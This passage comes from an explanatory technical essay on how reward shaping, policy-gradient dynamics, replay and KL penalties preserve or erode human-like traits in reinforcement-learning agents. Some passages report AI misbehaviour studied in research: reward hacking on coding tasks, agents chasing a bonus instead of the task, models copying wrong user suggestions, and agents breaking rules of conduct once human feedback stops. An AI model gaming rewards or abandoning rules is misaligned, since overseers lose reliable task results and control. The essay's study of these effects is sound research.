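| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

On the small grid, a tenfold increase in the bonus coefficient took the agent from solving the task every time to mostly failing. This looks like the abrupt switch in the two-policy example, though the larger bonus may also have made the task reward harder to learn from without changing the best policy. On the large grid, none of the coefficients helped.

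Outside NetHack, the best evidence on how the size of a language-model bonus affects behaviour comes from Crafter. Liu and colleagues used a coefficient of 1. Halving it reduced performance slightly, while doubling it was, in their word, "catastrophic". They concluded that the agent had started to pursue the bonus instead of the game's own reward.

These experiments measured success at the task, not resemblance to people, but they are evidence against keeping the language model's coefficient high to protect human-like behaviour. A high coefficient preserves whatever behaviour earns the most reward from the language model, which in MiniGrid was walking in circles. If the language model's reward is an imperfect description of human play, optimizing it harder can make an agent less human-like as well as less successful.

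### Paying the bonus back, or fading it out

Several methods let designers use an ordinary bonus during training without changing the best policy. Forbes and colleagues describe the simplest in their paper on intrinsic motivation, the general name for rewards that don't come from the task. The agent collects bonuses during the game and loses the accumulated total at the last step. The proof requires that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions. *Motif*'s reward would qualify, because it depends only on the messages so far. An agent rewarded for sparing its kitten would then lose that bonus when the game ended.

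When future rewards are discounted, the later deduction that cancels a bonus must be larger than the bonus itself. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 2 given 500 steps before the end requires a deduction of about 304, because a loss that far away is discounted to less than 1% of its size. Forbes and colleagues generalised the method so that the deduction can come after a fixed delay instead. With no delay, the deduction cancels the bonus immediately and leaves nothing to guide the agent.

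A bonus can also fade on a schedule. In 2022 Paniz Behboudian and colleagues proposed multiplying it by a factor that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. If C is 1,000, the bonus is gone after 1,000 episodes, and any remaining training uses only the task reward.

In the two-policy example, the human-like policy stops being the best one long before the bonus disappears. Suppose a2 is 0.1 and a1 starts at 1, so the ratio a2/a1 starts at 0.1. The ratio rises as a1 fades, and it passes 0.15 when a1 reaches two thirds. The blunt policy is then the best one for the remaining two thirds of the schedule. A neutral trait stays favoured until the bonus reaches zero, when it ties with the alternatives.

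Liu and colleagues' agent in Crafter had a different kind of fading bonus, which shrank as each goal became familiar. When they kept the bonus constant, the agent did slightly better early in training but much worse later, which they attribute to the agent repeating simple tasks. Fading was clearly the right choice for performance, but it suits human-like habits less well, because a habit is familiar by definition and its bonus would shrink.

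In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three of these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, a harder Atari game in which points are very rare. The methods subtracted the extra reward at the end of the game, subtracted it after a delay, or faded it out on a schedule. None did better than an ordinary novelty bonus, which is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. This is probably partly because the subtractions are large in long games.

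Forbes and colleagues did better with a new method that estimates separately how much task reward and how much bonus each action will lead to, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which actions are best. The agent can keep receiving a bonus indefinitely, and different actions can receive different amounts. But a human-like trait that lowers task reward still can't survive, because the method cuts the bonus for any action that the bonus would otherwise make best despite its lower task reward.

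The method also removes the incentive for traits that neither help nor harm the task. Its guarantee requires every action that was among the best for the task to remain so. If the lit and dark corridors are equally useful and the lit one earns a larger bonus, the ideal version of the method raises the bonus for the dark one until they tie again. Protecting task performance doesn't require this tie, because a small ordinary bonus would also leave performance intact at the optimum while keeping the agent in the lit corridor.

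### Potentials that change during training

A language model can also revise its scores while the agent is learning. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the best policies still don't change, as long as each state is scored with the potential that applies when the agent is there. The agent then loses on leaving a state exactly what it gained on arriving, even if other states' scores have changed in the meantime.

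Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how revising the shaping potential during training affects performance. In their main task, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, turned a written instruction into weights for five features, such as closeness to a landmark and avoiding collisions, and the weighted sum of these features served as the potential. Without shaping, the team succeeded 74.4% of the time. When the language model issued new weights before every episode, success fell to 15.2%. When each update combined one-fifth of the new weights with four-fifths of the previous ones, success was 86.7%.

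The shaping reward was only about 5% of the task reward, so its size can't explain the collapse. Keddouri and colleagues argue that changing the weights stops the shaping terms from cancelling. This is true of their formula if the weights change mid-episode, because it uses the earlier potential for both states of a move. But in the experiment the weights changed only between episodes, so the terms within each episode should still have cancelled.

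Their other explanation is more convincing. The agents learned from a store of 5,000 past episodes, with rewards calculated under whatever weights applied at the time, so each update mixed thousands of slightly different reward functions. But this may not fully explain the result, because a simpler learning method that used the same kind of store fell only from 80.0% to 75.2%. And in a foraging task that the unshaped agents almost never solved, constantly changing weights still raised success from 0.1% to 95.0%.

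In a last test, the researchers took a trained team that succeeded 80% of the time, fixed the weights to match a single new instruction, and trained it for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell to between 0% and 0.5% for all three instructions they tried. The potential stayed the same throughout each run, so the theorem applied and the best policy for the task hadn't changed. But the agents' value estimates still reflected the old potential. By Wiewiora's argument, replacing the potential is roughly equivalent to adding an error to everything the agents had learned, and they didn't recover within 5,000 episodes.

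## What longer training does to traits the task ignores or penalizes

In Keddouri and colleagues' last test, trained teams collapsed after a change that did not alter the best policy. Knowing the best policy is therefore not enough to predict how an agent will behave when training stops. Its behaviour also depends on the habits it starts with, how quickly training strengthens or weakens each one, and which actions it happens to try.

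### How hard training pushes each action

Many agents choose their actions through a softmax. Each action i has an adjustable number θ_i, called a logit, and the agent picks the action with probability

p_i = e^θ_i / (e^θ_1 + e^θ_2 + …)

Let r_i be the average reward for action i, and let R be the average reward the agent currently gets, the sum of p_j·r_j over all actions. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, move the logits in the direction that raises R fastest. A small increase in θ_i raises p_i by p_i·(1 − p_i) times that increase, and lowers every other p_j by p_i·p_j times it. Adding up what this does to the average reward gives

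∂R/∂θ_i = p_i·r_i − p_i·R = p_i·(r_i − R)

The difference r_i − R is the action's advantage, so the push on each action is its probability times its advantage.

Suppose an agent looking for the stairs takes the lit corridor 20% of the time, takes the dark one 10% of the time, and wanders the other 70%. Either corridor earns 1 and wandering earns 0, so R is 0.3. The push on the lit corridor is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the push on the dark one is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the push on wandering is 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21. Both corridors earn the same reward, but the lit one gets twice the push because the agent takes it twice as often.

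### Two equally good actions

Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, studied this situation in 2026 using a toy model in which two actions earn the same high reward and a third earns less. In the simulations that used exact averages, whichever of the two better actions was more likely at the start came to dominate. For the proof, Geodesic cites *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), which shows that the probability of inferior actions falls to zero and that the ratio between two equally good actions keeps shifting in favour of the one that started ahead.

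Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the takeover is ever complete, but in this idealised model it has to be. The pushes always add up to zero, as in the corridor example, so the sum of the logits never changes. The logits of the inferior actions fall without limit, so the logit of at least one good action must rise without limit. The proof also shows that the difference between e^−θ_dark and e^−θ_lit stays constant during training. As θ_lit grows, e^−θ_lit approaches zero, but the constant difference keeps e^−θ_dark above a fixed positive value. So θ_dark cannot grow without limit, and the lit corridor's share approaches 100%.

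This happens very slowly. In the corridor example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of taking the lit corridor reaches 80% after about 140 updates, when the dark one is at 13%. It reaches 90% after about 390 updates and 98% only after about 7,500. The advantage of either corridor equals the probability of wandering, so the updates get smaller as the agent masters the task. Which neutral trait becomes dominant is mostly decided while the agent still fails often, and a minority habit that survives this period could outlast any realistic training run.

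A language-model reward could therefore have a lasting effect even if designers withdraw it early. If the reward makes the agent prefer lit corridors while it is still learning, later training on the task alone would strengthen that preference. The same process would weaken a human habit that started out as the less common of two options.

Real language models may not show this amplification. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how behaviours change when a model goes from supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, to reinforcement learning. How common a behaviour was at the start partly predicted how common it was later, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Adding the behaviour's reward relative to the alternatives, measured on a few dozen groups of scored answers, improved the predictions. Behaviours rewarded more than the alternatives became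 more common, those rewarded less became less common, and those rewarded about the same stayed as common as at the start.

The two accounts compare the habit with different alternatives. In the toy model, the alternatives to the lit corridor include wandering, so taking the corridor is tied to success. If the agent instead preferred lit places just as strongly when it wandered as when it found the stairs, and a single logit controlled this preference, games with and without the habit would earn the same reward on average. The habit's advantage would then be zero, and training would not push it in either direction. A neutral trait can therefore spread or stay as common as it was, depending on whether it tends to accompany success.

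### A favoured action that earns slightly less

Geodesic also examined what happens when the action a model initially favours doesn't earn the most reward. In its example, a model can do coding tasks honestly and succeed on 80% of them, for an average reward of 0.8, or use a hack that always earns the full reward of 1.0. If the two start out equally likely, the model learns to use the hack. If the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to work honestly, and the hack replaces honest work only with further training. A human-like habit that reduced the task reward by a fifth would be replaced in the same way.

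The length of the delay depends on the starting probability of the higher-reward action. Once the agent has stopped failing outright, only the two actions matter. If ε is the probability of the higher-reward action, its logit rises at a rate of 0.2·ε·(1 − ε), and the logit of the favoured action falls at the same rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the higher-reward action becomes as likely as the favoured one after about 330 updates if it starts at 10%, about 2,700 at 1%, and about 25,000 at 0.1%. When the starting probability is small, making it ten times smaller makes the delay almost ten times longer.

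The agent's behaviour shows little change for most of this period. In the run that starts at 1%, the agent still chooses the higher-reward action only about 2% of the time after half of the 2,700 updates. That share then rises from 5% to 95% in about 1,200 updates. Someone who tested the agent halfway through would find the human-like habit almost unchanged and could easily conclude that it was stable.

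A different optimizer can remove most of this protection. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent, which corrects for how strongly each logit affects the policy, turns the softmax dynamics into the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. An action's rarity no longer weakens its updates, and the log-odds between the two actions change at a constant rate equal to the difference in reward. At the same learning rate, the higher-reward action reaches 50% probability after about 230 updates from a start of 1%, and about 345 from 0.1%. A trait that lowers reward and would have survived tens of thousands of ordinary updates disappears after a few hundred.

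Rescaling the rewards can have a similar effect on traits that lower the reward only slightly. Many language models train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score higher than the rest. In the version that *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes, a group has 16 answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other fifteen, divided by the standard deviation of the group. If fifteen answers show a human-like habit and score 0.8, while one lacks it and scores 1.0, the one without the habit gets an advantage of 4. It would still get 4 if the other fifteen had scored 0.998. When nothing else varies within the group, training therefore pushes against a habit that lowers the reward by 0.002 as strongly as one that lowers it by 0.2. In practice, the answers also differ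 in other ways that affect the reward, and these differences often obscure an effect as small as 0.002.

### What small samples change

Agents don't know the average reward for each action, so they update on the results of a limited number of attempts. Each update therefore reflects how often an action happened to appear in those attempts, rather than its actual probability. Geodesic simulated this for two good actions that started out equally likely. With exact averages they would have stayed equally likely, but with samples each run drifted towards one or the other, because an action that happened to come up more often early on became more likely to come up again. Small batches and large steps made the runs differ more.

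Sampling also makes it unpredictable how long a penalized trait will last. In groups of eight attempts, an action with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups, and the other groups contain no direct evidence about it. A run could go for a long time without trying the higher-reward action, or try it twice in the first few updates and keep using it from then on. Some of Geodesic's starting points kept the hack rare for the whole run under exact averages, but with small samples, some runs from the same points learned it.

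Identically configured agents could therefore end up with different habits. This may be why the pet-killing rate of *Motif*'s agents varied so much between runs, although Klissarov and colleagues didn't trace the cause. Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that language models will behave this way. The toy models have three actions and one task, while in NetHack a single network sets the action probabilities for thousands of situations.

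### Choosing among ready-made behaviours

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models in which this kind of competition is easy to see. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as one of two characters with about equal probability. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The questions are the same under both labels. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers.

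The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. It was still answering the same questions when they were labelled A, so training had changed which of two existing behaviours it used rather than making it forget how to answer.

Another experiment used three characters that answer questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. After fine-tuning, the model behaved like the 2024 character 78% of the time. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, it behaved like the 2025 character 81% of the time. After a further round on 2026 questions, it behaved like the 2026 character 96% of the time, although that character had supplied only 5% of the original examples. The experiment confirms that a rare behaviour can displace common ones when it earns more reward. The round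 on 2025 questions rewarded the 2025 and 2026 characters equally, because both answer those questions. The 2025 character had supplied three times as many of the original examples as the 2026 character, and it became the more common of the two, as the toy model predicts. But 81% is little more than the 75% it would have reached if the two had displaced the 2024 character and kept their three-to-one ratio, so this is only weak evidence that training amplifies an initial advantage.

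For human-like agents, the worrying case is a trait that shows only in situations missing from training. In a third toy model, Geodesic gave two motives the same effect on behaviour in training but different effects elsewhere. Runs that started with different shares of the two motives looked the same throughout training but behaved differently in new situations. On the early levels of a dungeon, it could be just as hard to tell whether an agent leaves its kitten alone because it is generally reluctant to do harm or because it has found nothing to gain from harming it.

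### How an unrewarded trait can grow

In the experiment with Alice and Bob, the reward depended only on the answer, but the share of responses that began with Alice's name rose from about half to nearly all because the name always came with correct answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with an equation that George Price published in 1970 for traits under natural selection.

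Give every response, or every game an agent might play, a trait score s, such as 1 if the agent takes lit corridors and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score, weighted by how likely each game is. An update multiplies the probability of each game by some factor ω, which is above 1 for games that training reinforces and below 1 for the others. The new trait level is the average of ω·s under the old probabilities. Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, the average of ω is 1, and the change in the trait level is

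ΔT = average of ω·s − average of s = Cov(ω, s)

A trait therefore changes by exactly its covariance with reinforcement. The full equation has a second term, for cases where the score of a given response changes during training. That can happen when researchers measure the trait from a network's internal activity, but not when they measure it from behaviour, because if the agent took the lit corridor in a game, later training doesn't change that.

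Suppose half of an agent's games are careful and half reckless, and it takes lit corridors in 80% of the careful games and 40% of the reckless ones, so the trait level is 0.6. Careful games score higher, so an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of reckless games by 0.8. Careful games now make up 60% of games, and the trait level rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, even though the corridors' lighting had no effect on the score.

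Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined how often it earned a reward, and a trait that the reward ignored. They varied the correlation between the trait and quality, and trained the policy for 2,000 updates. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, while the reward rose in the same way every time.

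They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control, each prompt included a suggested answer from the user, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After training, they replaced one wrong suggestion with another and measured how far the model's answers moved with it.

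The model ended up ignoring the suggestions in the control and when they were right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so copying it was never a good strategy. When the suggestions were right 50% of the time, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. At 75% and at 90%, two runs in three did.

Copying got less reward in these runs than solving the questions would have. A model that always copies suggestions that are right half of the time gets half of the available reward, while the control model learned to solve 99% of the questions when they came without suggestions. Copying probably spread because it raised reward before the model was good at arithmetic. Each run lasted only 100 updates, so arithmetic might have displaced copying later. But a model that copies almost every time seldom tries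 anything else, and Geodesic's toy model predicts that the change would take a long time.

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger Qwen model during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving afterwards. Features that initially correlated with neither stayed close to their starting levels, which is consistent with the pattern in *Beam Model Technical Report*.

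The equation closely matched the measured changes in all three experiments, but this is expected. The factor ω is calculated by comparing the policy before and after an update, so the formula is an exact identity and any mismatch comes from sampling. As Soubki and colleagues say, it accounts for past changes and doesn't forecast future ones. The covariance can also change sign during training. Early on, a cautious NetHack agent might score more than a reckless one because it survives longer, and habits associated with caution would spread. If the agent later learns to descend quickly and survive, those habits would start to decline under the same reward.

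### What an imitation-trained start leaves behind

An agent can also learn human-like habits by imitation before reinforcement learning begins. Its starting policy then determines which actions it tries often enough for training to reinforce them.

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, tested what starting from imitation contributes in Klask, a tabletop game in which players steer pegs with magnets under the board. They trained simulated players from either a random start or a policy that imitated recorded play. The reward was either sparse, with 10 points gained or lost per goal, or dense, with extra rewards for things like staying near the ball. They trained each combination five times, and all players faced the same opponent.

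| Reward | Start | Episodes ending with own peg in the goal | Average episode length, in steps | Goals scored per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Random | 34% | 97.9 | 0.123 |
| Sparse | Imitation | 13% | 136.3 | 0.138 |
| Dense | Random | 5.1% | 153.2 | 0.130 |
| Dense | Imitation | 6.7% | 149.9 | 0.128 |

With the sparse reward, the imitation start seems to have kept players from blundering into their own goal early in training. Results varied widely, and only two of the five random starts collapsed into this behaviour. Only the difference in episode length has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly (2.2 to 74.5 steps). With the dense reward, the starting policy made no detectable difference. Sohm and colleagues measured results but not style, so players from different starts may still have moved differently. But their findings suggest that a detailed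 task reward can remove the effects of the starting policy, at least on how well the agent plays.

Imitation can have a lasting effect when it introduces a useful behaviour that the agent would otherwise rarely try. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a language-model agent that works through long documents and can compress its notes to save space. After imitation training, the agent compressed its notes more than four times as often as an agent without that training, but was no more accurate. Reinforcement learning cut back the excess within about 20 steps, then slightly increased compression until the end of training. The final agent was 8.8 percentage points more accurate than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. That agent had seldom compressed its notes well enough to earn a reward, so it learned to avoid compression.

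A model that starts with a very narrow range of behaviour can stay narrow during further training. In *POPE* (2026), language models that had first imitated solutions to hard problems concentrated their probability on a small set of continuations, and stayed that way during reinforcement learning. They rarely tried other approaches and solved fewer problems as a result. A human-like habit could last just as long if the agent never tried the alternative, but the agent would lose some ability to improve.

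When the agent does try alternatives that take less effort, it loses habits that take more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handles requests for medication refills. Supervised training taught it to ask an average of 2.8 questions per case, which helped with high-risk patients but wasted effort on routine ones. Its value on high-risk cases was +0.195. Early in reinforcement learning, ordinary GRPO had reduced this to −0.007, while a method that assigns credit to individual steps kept it at +0.205. With further training, both versions ended up asking too little, so the second method only delayed the loss. The overall reward improved, so anyone who tracked only the average would have missed this.

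*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* warns that even a convention, such as answering in the script of the user's language, can disappear quickly if no reward mentions it. Under the softmax model, a strictly neutral convention shouldn't disappear this way, so perhaps such conventions aren't neutral in practice. If a model reasons slightly better in English, for example, its correct answers would contain less native script, and the convention would decline through the same covariance that spreads other traits.

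OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined a broader kind of prior by training a model the size of o4-mini on documents about aligned or misaligned AI, before the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The documents influenced behaviour in settings close to those they described. In tests where the model acted as an agent, they made no distinguishable difference, and additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than either set of documents.

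### When human feedback stops

None of these studies varied how much human-like training an agent received before the task reward took over. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) varies this, first in theory and then with small neural networks. The agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In the first phase, people decide which choice to reward. In the second, called a sandbox, only completing the task earns a reward.

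Their theoretical learner keeps a tally for each situation. Suppose people have rewarded good conduct n_H times in some situation and never rewarded the task there. After n further encounters in the sandbox, the learner breaks the rule with probability

(1 + n) / (2 + n_H + n)

With n_H = 100, this starts at about 1% and reaches 50% when n is also 100. Reversing ten times as much human feedback takes ten times as long.

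The first violation comes much earlier. After n sandbox encounters, the chance of a violation at the next one is roughly n/n_H. Over n encounters, these small chances add up to about n²/(2·n_H), so the typical wait for a first violation grows only with the square root of n_H.

| Earlier human feedback, in encounters | Sandbox encounters until violations reach 50% | Sandbox encounters until a first violation is more likely than not |
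|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

These waits are for a single agent. With 1,000 encounters' worth of human feedback, a first violation becomes likely after 4 sandbox encounters instead of 37 if an evaluator watches 100 copies acting at once.

An agent can resist retraining in proportion to its earlier training without keeping a tally. For example, a softmax agent might start undecided between two actions, with human feedback giving 1 for good conduct and 0 for the task, and the sandbox giving the reverse. If the updates use exact averages, each sandbox update reverses an earlier one, so a thousand updates of human feedback take a thousand sandbox updates to undo. If the difference in reward is only a fifth as large in the sandbox, undoing them takes five thousand.

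The protection depends on how the learner weights past outcomes. Brennan and colleagues also consider a learner that moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome each time. This learner reaches a 50% violation rate within 7 encounters in the sandbox, however much human feedback came first.

The networks learned from 144 situations, 60 of which had a rule that people never wanted broken. Human feedback lasted about 139 encounters per situation, and the sandbox about 21. Some networks learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and chose each action with the probability they had predicted for it. Others learned by reinforcement from their own choices. Half the networks trained only on the newest observation, and the other half on samples from their whole history, a technique called replay.

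Without replay, the predicting networks broke the rules more than 99% of the time after 3.5 sandbox encounters per situation. With full replay, they broke them 12% of the time after 21 encounters, close to the 13.6% the formula gives. Replay made an even bigger difference for the reinforcement learners. Without it, they always chose the task after 10 encounters, while with full replay they continued to obey the rules every time.

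Shared weights probably help explain why the collapse without replay is so fast. In the softmax model each action has its own logit, but a network that learns to choose the task in one situation becomes more likely to choose it in others. The reverse experiment, in which the sandbox came first, supports this explanation. A predicting network without replay needed only about 30 rounds of human feedback, far fewer than one per situation, to bring its violations below 10%. Networks with full replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds, because they also retained what the sandbox had taught them.

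Brennan and colleagues also compare learning a rule from human feedback with a built-in prohibition. In NetHack, designers could remove the option of attacking the pet. No amount of training would restore it, but the agent also couldn't learn that it sometimes has good reason to attack, for instance if the pet has turned hostile. A strong initial bias against attacking is less rigid. If the bias were equivalent to 10,000 encounters and were followed by 100 actual encounters with human feedback, it would take about 10,100 sandbox encounters to reverse, though a first violation would still be likely after 119.

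The theory assumes that the learner recognises each situation and sees which action would have earned the reward, even when it chose the other one, but a NetHack agent learns only from what it tries. The networks are also tiny, with two numbers as input and one probability as output. Brennan and colleagues propose repeating the experiment on a language model, with and without replay, but haven't run it.

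Even where replay works, it may not amount to durable memory. The replaying reinforcement learner trains on its whole history, in which good conduct earned the reward 139 times per situation and the task had done so 21 times by the end of the experiment. On that record, good conduct is the better choice. The equivalent for an agent like *Motif*'s would be to keep training on old games with the language model's reward still attached, so that the reward remains but its share shrinks. On this reading, replay should stop protecting good conduct once sandbox encounters outnumber human ones, and the experiment stopped about a seventh of the way to that point.

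## How a penalty for leaving a human-like policy works, and when it fails

A KL penalty applies at every update, so newer experience can't dilute it the way it can dilute replayed human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as the most popular way to stop language models from over-optimizing a learned reward. The agent still moves away from the reference policy, to a compromise between that policy and the reward. A short calculation shows exactly where that compromise lies.

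### The best policy under the penalty

Let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, π_ref(a) the probability under the reference policy, and r(a) the reward. With a penalty coefficient β, the agent maximises expected reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref), or

J(π) = Σ π(a)·[r(a) − β·ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))]

To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π_ref(a)·e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(a)·e^(r(a)/β) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(a) and substituting the result into J makes π_ref cancel, leaving

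J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only best policy. In a game with many steps, the same formula holds in each state if r(a) is the total reward that follows the action minus later penalties. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the equivalent proof for an agent's whole course of action.

For any two actions, the formula multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. When the gap is zero, the ratio doesn't change. For example, if the reference policy takes a lit corridor twice as often as an equally good dark one, the best policy does too. The penalty therefore keeps neutral traits in their human proportions, whereas Geodesic's toy model predicts that, without a penalty, the more common of two equally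 good habits slowly takes over.

### A rare action that earns more

The penalty protects a trait less well when the trait lowers the reward. Suppose the reference policy attacks the kitten 0.1% of the time and otherwise swaps places with it, attacking earns 1 more unit of reward, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.2. Attacking then gets a weight of 0.001·e^(1/0.2) = 0.001·e^5 ≈ 0.148, and swapping keeps 0.999, so the agent attacks 0.148/1.147, or about 13%, of the time. If every reward doubles, the exponent becomes 10, the weight on attacking rises to about 22, and the agent attacks about 96% of the time.

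Only the ratio of reward to β appears in the formula, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A fixed β therefore protects human-like behaviour less as the task reward grows, whether because the designers raised its coefficient or because the agent got better at collecting points. In the earlier invented example, a careful style lost the agent 20 points at first and 400 after it improved, so β would have to rise twentyfold to protect the style equally well throughout.

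Attacking becomes the more common choice when the gap exceeds β·ln 999, which is about 1.4 here. A reference that attacks less often doesn't raise this threshold much. If it attacked only 0.01% of the time, the threshold would be about 1.8.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the formula a second interpretation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is a prior belief about what the agent will do, and the reward acts as evidence, with a likelihood proportional to e^(r/β). The policy that maximises J is the posterior, the belief after the evidence. In the kitten example, the prior odds of attacking are 1 to 999 and the evidence favours attacking by 148 to 1, so the posterior odds are 148 to 999. Doubling the reward is like counting the same evidence twice, so the evidence then favours attacking by about 22,000 (148²) to 1.

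Like any posterior, π* gives some probability to everything the prior allowed. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that a KL penalty prevents a policy from collapsing onto one action. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reach the opposite conclusion, proving that once the gap divided by β is large enough, the best policy gives nearly all its probability to one strategy. Both proofs are right, because a probability can be tiny without being zero. If the rewards in the kitten example triple, the agent still swaps places with the kitten 0.03% of the time, which is too rare to count as a surviving habit.

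Some traits are a matter of degree, such as the gap a driver leaves to the car in front. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) solves a case where the reference behaviour follows a bell curve and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. Suppose people leave a gap of 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the task reward is highest at 1 second. With a reward weight of 1 and a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the agent's average gap settles at 1.5 seconds. With β = 0.05, it drops to 1.09 seconds. The penalty protects a trait better when people behave more alike. If the standard deviation were 0.25, the average would be 1.8 seconds with β = 0.5.

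### The penalty in the other direction

The alternative is to penalise KL(π_ref‖π), which weights each action by its probability under the reference policy. Let h be the probability that the agent swaps places with the kitten. Leaving out terms that don't depend on h, the agent maximises

(1 − h)·1 + 0.2·[0.999·ln h + 0.001·ln(1 − h)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.1998/h = 1 + 0.0002/(1 − h)

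The last term is negligible, so h is about 0.2. The agent swaps places 20% of the time and attacks 80% of the time. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) derive the general solution, β·π_ref(a)/(λ − r(a)). The number λ is above the highest reward and is chosen so the probabilities add up to 1. In this example, λ is 1.00025, which gives the same 20%.

When the reward gap is well above β, the human-like share is about β divided by the gap, so it roughly halves each time the gap doubles. Under the other penalty, the share eventually falls exponentially as the gap grows.

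| Reward gap, with β = 0.2 | Human-like share with KL(π‖π_ref) | Human-like share with KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 39.9% |
| 1 | 87% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.0002% | 5% |

KL(π‖π_ref) penalizes adopting an action that people rarely take, while KL(π_ref‖π) penalizes abandoning an action that people often take. Under the second penalty, it hardly matters how rare the attack was in the reference policy, and the human habit starts to weaken as soon as the reward gap exceeds β. But the penalty for abandoning the habit completely is infinite, so some of it survives at any reward. The first penalty is better when a habit has to hold almost every time against small gains in reward, and the second is better when the policy has to keep some probability of a human action even though the task reward might become very large.

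Cornelisse and colleagues' driving penalty is KL(π_ref‖π). The tree search that Jacob and colleagues used for chess and Go approximates the same penalty, but their method for Diplomacy does not. Designers may not get the direction of KL divergence they intended. GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty averages to KL(π‖π_ref), but Zhang and Ba show that its gradient, which changes the policy, is that of KL(π_ref‖π).

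In mathematics training, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results with KL(π‖π_ref), probably because the alternative kept the model's choices more varied than was useful. That variety could help preserve human style.

Zhang and Ba also list the best policies under several other divergences. With one of them, Neyman's χ², the human-like share falls only with the inverse square root of the gap. In the kitten example it would be 45% at a gap of 1 and still 22% at a gap of 4. Jensen–Shannon divergence performs far worse, because it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.2, the penalty for leaving the reference completely would be at most 0.14, which a gap of 1 easily outweighs. The same β isn't equally strict for every divergence, so these figures show how fast the protection declines, not which penalty is best.

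### Longer training, weaker penalties and moving references

The equation J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*) also shows what longer training does. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that a policy falls short of the best possible objective by β times its divergence from π*. Every update that raises the objective therefore brings the policy closer to π*. In the first version of the kitten example, an agent trained for ten times as long still attacks about 13% of the time. Without the penalty, it would eventually attack every time.

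An agent that hasn't yet learned that attacking increases its reward may still start attacking as it trains toward this compromise. But neither longer training nor a stronger optimizer will push it beyond π* while the rewards, β and the reference stay the same.

This assumes that the network can represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it can't. As β shrinks, the network can no longer represent π*, and training tends towards policies that produce almost the same output every time. Neutral traits could then disappear even though the formula preserves them.

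An explicit penalty may also add little in short runs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training with a penalty often does no better than training without one and stopping once the policy has diverged by a set amount. However, early stopping doesn't help designers who want to keep training to improve performance on the task.

Reducing β during training lets human-like behaviour decline further. Halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the best policy's attack rate from 13% to 96%, and the human habit disappears as β approaches zero. The agent's behaviour would have been stable at any fixed β, but as β falls, the best policy changes and the agent follows it.

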